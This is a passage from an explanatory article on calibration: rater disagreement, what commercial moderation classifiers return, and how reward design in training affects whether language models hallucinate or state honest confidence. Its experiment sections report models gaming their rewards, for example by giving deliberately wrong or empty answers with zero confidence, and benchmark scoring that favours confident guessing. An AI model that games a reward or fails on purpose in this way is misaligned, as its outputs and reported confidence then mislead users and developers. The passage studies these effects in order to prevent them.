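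*Instance-Level Costs* raises a different objection, that distributional measures test whether a classifier matches human opinion, not whether it leads to good decisions. If a platform removes comments rated above 50%, a classifier that changes its rating of some comments from 5% to a more accurate 30% gets a much better score but removes the same comments. The improvement matters only if somebody uses a lower cut-off or reads the percentage itself.

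### When disagreement is a mistake

Some of the variation in human judgment is clearly noise, although *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which argues for training on vote shares, states that this variation "isn't noise". If one rater in five overlooks the word "not", training on the vote share teaches the classifier to give the wrong label a probability of 20%.

VariErr NLI, the source of LeWiDi's sentence pairs, used two rounds of rating to find such slips. Four people first labeled 500 pairs and explained each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. All four then judged whether each explanation was valid, for a total of 7,732 judgments. If a rater rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a slip. If the other raters accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the pair probably has two reasonable readings. The second round requires four judgments per explanation,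 so few developers could afford it for a large dataset.

Leonardelli and colleagues used only the labels from the first round, so systems in the competition earned credit for predicting the raters' mistakes as well as their real differences of opinion. Two teams tied for first place in predicting these vote shares, and one of them tried to measure ambiguity automatically. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each pair and checked which ones implied one another, on the theory that an ambiguous pair produces explanations that don't imply one another.

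CIFAR-10H used a simpler filter. Participants saw an obvious image every 20 images, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got too many of these wrong. This removes careless people but not a careful person's occasional slips. But some errors are useful for training. If someone mistakes a blurry cat for a dog, the mistake shows that the two look alike in that picture, whereas random clicks would add about the same doubt to every picture of a cat. In the DenseNet table, each image's vote shares predicted human votes better than the average shares of its class (0.32 against 0.39, where lower is better), so the votes contain information about individual pictures.

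### What three moderation services return

Companies that sell moderation classifiers decide how much of the distribution their customers see. As of December 2026, three large providers return different things.

OpenAI's moderation classifier returns a yes/no flag and a confidence score for each category. A customer can choose another cut-off, but a score of 0.86 doesn't necessarily mean an 86% probability that the content belongs in the category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they are calibrated. A score of 0 can also mean that the classifier didn't check the input. It checks images for only some categories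 and, according to the documentation, gives them a score of 0 for the rest, such as harassment. A separate field lists which inputs the classifier checked, but a customer who stores only the scores loses that information.

Google's filters for its Gemini models give two scores for each category, one for the probability that a response is harmful and one for the severity of the harm. Each score comes with a level: negligible, low, medium or high. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content, which is "high", and a severity score of 0.43, which is "medium". Other examples also label a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31 "medium", so the same label can stand for quite different scores. The filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and customers get no scores when it is off.

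Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns only a severity score. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity as how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, on a scale from 0 to 7 for text. Customers can choose a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighboring levels and is the only scale available for images. For violent text, level 4 includes claims that victims of abuse deserve the abuse, and level 5 includes direct instructions for harming particular people, but both become 4 on the shorter scale. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails also report four levels, from "safe" to "high".

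### Why probability and severity are different

Suppose one comment is almost certainly a mild insult, and another is probably a joke but has a 10% chance of being a serious threat. If publishing a mild insult costs 1 and publishing a serious threat costs 50, the expected costs are

$$0.95 \times 1 = 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10 \times 50 = 5.$$

A filter that uses only probability would block the insult and publish the threat. A filter that uses only the most likely severity would do the same, because the second comment is most likely harmless. Google notes that content can have a low probability and a high severity, or the reverse. Its programming interface uses both scores by default, but the settings page in its web console uses only probability.

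Even both the probability and severity scores may not be enough to calculate expected harm. Google describes severity as how harmful a response might be. This could mean how harmful the response would be if it were harmful at all, in which case multiplying severity by probability gives a rough measure of expected harm. But if the severity score already reflects the chance that the response is harmless, multiplying would count the probability twice.

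| Service | What it returns for each category | What a customer can still do | What the output leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flag and confidence score | Choose any cut-off later | Severity, except through separate categories such as "graphic violence" |
| Google, with the filter on | Scores and levels for probability and severity | Choose cut-offs for both | How the probability is spread over degrees of harm |
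| Microsoft | Severity level | Block from a chosen level upward | How sure the classifier was |

A severity of 4 from Microsoft could come from a classifier that gave 4 a high probability or from one that gave 4 and 7 similar probabilities, so a customer can't pick out doubtful cases to send to a human moderator. None of the three outputs includes a prediction of how readers' judgments would be split, although any of these companies could train a classifier to give one if it kept its raters' individual votes.

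## Training experiments that reward right answers or honest probabilities

A moderation classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so it always has a probability for each one. A language model that answers an open question, such as when someone was born, usually writes one answer. How developers train the model affects whether it also learns to express doubt. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

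### Why this reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. A random date has an expected reward of 1/365, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing is likewise better than abstaining on any question where the model has some chance of being right. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, even if the model adds "I'm only 10% sure", so training pushes the model toward its most likely answer but doesn't reward it for stating its confidence accurately.

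Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as facts. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument is mostly about tests. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, so a version that guesses looks better than one that admits doubt. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair response that contains invented facts.

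*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that always abstains is useless, so a developer has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers.

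### Charging for wrong answers

The developer can set that level with a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. Answering has an expected reward of

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the developer should therefore set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for 75%.) A developer can get the same effect without negative scores by scoring a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, the threshold.

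Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, and adding it to the benchmarks developers already use instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure will do badly on a test with a 90% threshold, and a more cautious model will do badly on an ordinary test. Stating the penalty lets the same model do well on both. Gneiting likewise advises telling forecasters in advance how their point forecasts will be scored.

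They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models from 2025. They also tried a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The scores below are averages per question.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, not stated, no check | Penalty of 1, stated, no check | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
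| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But it greatly reduced wrong answers. Judging by the difference between its scores with and without the penalty, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score.

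Stating the penalty helped even without the check, most of all for Grok 4, so the models adjusted to it, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero and would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the penalty encourages developers to adopt the check at every penalty level, including zero. But at zero they used a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The original check also improved scores when the researchers applied the penalty without stating it, so for the decision to adopt the check, penalizing errors mattered more than stating the penalty. The experiment didn't train any model, so it shows which behavior each scoring system favors but not how much hallucination the scoring causes.

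### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A penalty with one threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to write an answer and then a probability $q$ that the answer is right. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2,$$

the usual reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

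$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only if the model states $q = p$. An honest answer therefore earns $p^2$. Because this rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and sacrificing accuracy for a better confidence score would lower its reward.

This reward is closely related to the credit for abstaining. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above the threshold $t$, and the developer averages its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer then scores

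$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q^2)$. In both cases this is half of one plus Damani and colleagues' reward. Their method therefore suits a developer who doesn't know how costly errors will be for the people who use the model, just as the Brier score suits a platform that hasn't chosen a cut-off.

Training must reward right answers as well as honest probabilities. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states the probability $p$ that its answer is right loses $p(1-p)$ on average. The easiest way to lose nothing is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier score, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to 0%.

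The choice of scoring rule matters too. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For a coin-flip answer, this is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Right answer and Brier score | Right answer and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
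| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A developer can reduce the problem by giving more points for right answers. If a right answer gets 5 points instead of 1, only attempts with less than about a 2% chance score lower than a deliberately wrong answer. No finite reward removes the problem entirely, because the log penalty has no upper limit. But if the developer keeps all stated probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, as some do anyway, 7 points are enough. With the Brier score, 1 point is the smallest reward that prevents the problem.

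Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. After training with the log score, it gave the invalid answer "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. After training with the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The prompt made the log-score model's strategy easy to find, because it included the option of answering "−1" with zero confidence when unsure. On a realistic set of questions, a model trained with the log score didn't learn to fail on purpose and was only slightly less accurate than one trained with the Brier score (59.5% against 62.1%).

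### Results on trivia and mathematics

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. A reader can answer each HotpotQA question by combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed.

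They compared their reward with the usual one, and with a method that uses more compute because it trains a second model of the same size to estimate how likely the first model's answers are to be right. The "other tasks" in the table are six sets of questions for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
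|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
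| Mathematics: right answers only, with a second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: right answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the new reward barely lowered accuracy on the trained tasks and greatly reduced the calibration error. The model trained with the usual reward stated about 100% confidence in everything. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, the score of a model that is always certain and wrong 37% of the time.

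The table shows that ordinary training improved calibration on the trained tasks. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate while remaining almost certain of every answer. The harm to calibration that Damani and colleagues describe appears only on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

How much did the model learn about which of its answers were wrong? If it had stated 62% for every question on HotpotQA, its Brier score would have been

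$$0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 0.24.$$

The new reward lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of that improvement could have come from stating a single number, the model's average accuracy, for every question, just as a fixed 75% corrected most of the error in Kargi and Salinas's leaderboards. But the remaining gain is real. In comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, the model trained with the new reward gave the right one higher confidence 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The model rewarded only for right answers did so 50% of the time, which is chance. The confidence was more informative on questions with missing paragraphs, where the Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always stating the average.

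The improvement came mainly from the reward and only partly from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. Without that reasoning, the model trained with the new reward still had a calibration error of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the model rewarded for right answers to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A version trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31. That result is weak evidence for or against Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because the researchers told this model never to abstain when they collected its confidence figures, so they tested a skill that its reward hadn't trained.

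### Does stated confidence carry over to new tasks?

On average, the improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. The model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21 on those tasks, less than half the error after ordinary training but seven times its error on HotpotQA itself.

| Task | Accuracy | Calibration error, right answers only | Calibration error, right answers and confidence |
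|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The accuracy column is for the model trained with the new reward. Its confidence matched its accuracy best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA. The errors suggest that its average confidence was roughly 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and roughly 60% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. It had learned to be less sure of harder questions, but its confidence stayed too close to the level that was right for HotpotQA.

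On CommonsenseQA, both the untrained model and the one rewarded only for right answers were better calibrated than the model trained with the new reward. Damani and colleagues call this a coincidence, because a model that is always nearly certain will look calibrated on any task where it is nearly always right. That fits the model rewarded only for right answers, whose confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Even so, a user who needed reliable percentages on that task would have been worse off with the model trained with the new reward.

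The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence figures were consistent with one another. If a model gives several different answers to a question and only one can be right, its confidence figures for them should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar tasks, though less so than after ordinary training.

Adding a short phase before the main training reduced the model's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, to 43.8%. In this phase, the model was trained on 500 examples, written by DeepSeek-R1, of detailed doubts about solutions to mathematics problems. Afterward, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A short warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so a habit picked up from mathematics problems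 caused much of the loss.

Damani and colleagues found the same benefit when they repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. For OLMo-2-7B, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on other tasks, compared with 0.38 and 0.48 for the usual reward. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.23 and 0.17, compared with 0.36 and 0.29. The two versions of each model differed in accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. These results show that the method works on other small models, but they aren't an independent check because the same group ran the training with the same data.

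A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions, even when a model learns directly from the correct probabilities instead of by trial and error. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained models to give a probability for each option on a list, using the sum of the log and Brier scores. Their main model passes its own output through the same layers up to eight times before giving an answer. Going from three passes to eight raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.0%, but it also raised calibration error from 0.082 to 0.093. The rise in calibration error is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance, but Gan and colleagues found that confidence kept growing after the answers had settled. SmolLM2-1.7B, a much less accurate model trained with the same data and scores, had the lowest calibration error, 0.069. More than half of the test questions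 came from sources absent from the training data, and training can match probabilities to outcomes only on the questions it includes.

### Five proper scores as rewards for a forecaster

When a model forecasts whether an event will happen, it can't choose an easier event or fail on purpose. A proper score can therefore safely be the whole reward, and even the log score needs no extra reward for right answers.

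Turtel and colleagues tested five such scores on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. A typical question was whether US consumer prices would be at least 4% higher in March 2026 than a year before. The model read summaries of news articles published before a cut-off date and wrote a probability, and the events resolved 7 to 90 days later. All five versions had the same training settings apart from the reward. Lower is better in the first three columns of the table.

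| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, weight near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

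Training with each of the five rewards improved the model's Brier score. In the test, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster that said 28.5% every time would score 0.204. The untrained model improved on that constant forecast by 0.018, and training with the log or Brier reward more than doubled its improvement over the constant forecast.

All five scores have the same best report, so with unlimited data and training, a flexible enough model should reach the same forecasts under each. But the training lasted only 200 steps, and the scores differ in how strongly they correct particular mistakes. The model made eight forecasts for each question. Training compared each forecast's reward with the average reward for the eight, then made the better forecasts more likely and the worse ones less likely, by amounts that depended on the differences in reward.

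Suppose an event happens after forecasts of 5% and 15%. The second forecast is better by 0.18 under the Brier score and by 1.10 under the log score. For forecasts of 45% and 55%, the differences are 0.10 and 0.20. The log score therefore rewards the improvement at the low end 5.5 times as much as the one in the middle, and the Brier score rewards it 1.8 times as much. Under the beta score with its weight near 0.5, the reward at the low end is less than 1/200 of the reward in the middle. The model trained with that beta score had a calibration error almost as high as the untrained model's, as one would expect if training left its low probabilities mostly unchanged.

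The standard training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which can undo the benefit of a proper score. Turtel and colleagues deliberately left this step out. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 0% and 10%, for an event with a true chance of 10%. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the 0% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.01. One time in ten it happens, and the 10% forecast is better by 0.19. The honest forecast therefore scores better on average. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so training favors the forecast that wins more often, which is 0%, and the model would learn to exaggerate.

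The exact ranking of the five rewards isn't reliable, because the main comparison trained each version only once. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the log and Brier rewards. The three models trained on the Brier reward had Brier scores between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a range wider than the gaps among the best four versions in the table. On average, the log reward was slightly better even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). It also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst model had a slightly higher error (0.063) than the best Brier-trained model (0.059).

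The Brier-trained and log-trained models differed more consistently when the researchers used a statistical model to split the forecasts' errors into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is how closely the forecasts follow what later happens, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models had more information, but the log-trained ones had less noise and bias. If this holds elsewhere, the Brier reward may suit a developer who averages many forecasts, since averaging reduces noise, and the log reward may suit one who acts on a single forecast.

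Combining forecasts can also improve accuracy, with less compute than training. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training with the best rewards. Taking the median helped the trained models less, but the median of five forecasts from the Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier score in the study, 0.161.

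The study used one base model and one set of questions. The versions of the model also wrote responses of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computation. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software generated the questions, so they have an interest in showing that training on such questions works. The test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the model would stay calibrated on other subjects or over much longer horizons. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list calibration under such changes among the needs for future work in their survey of AI forecasters, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.
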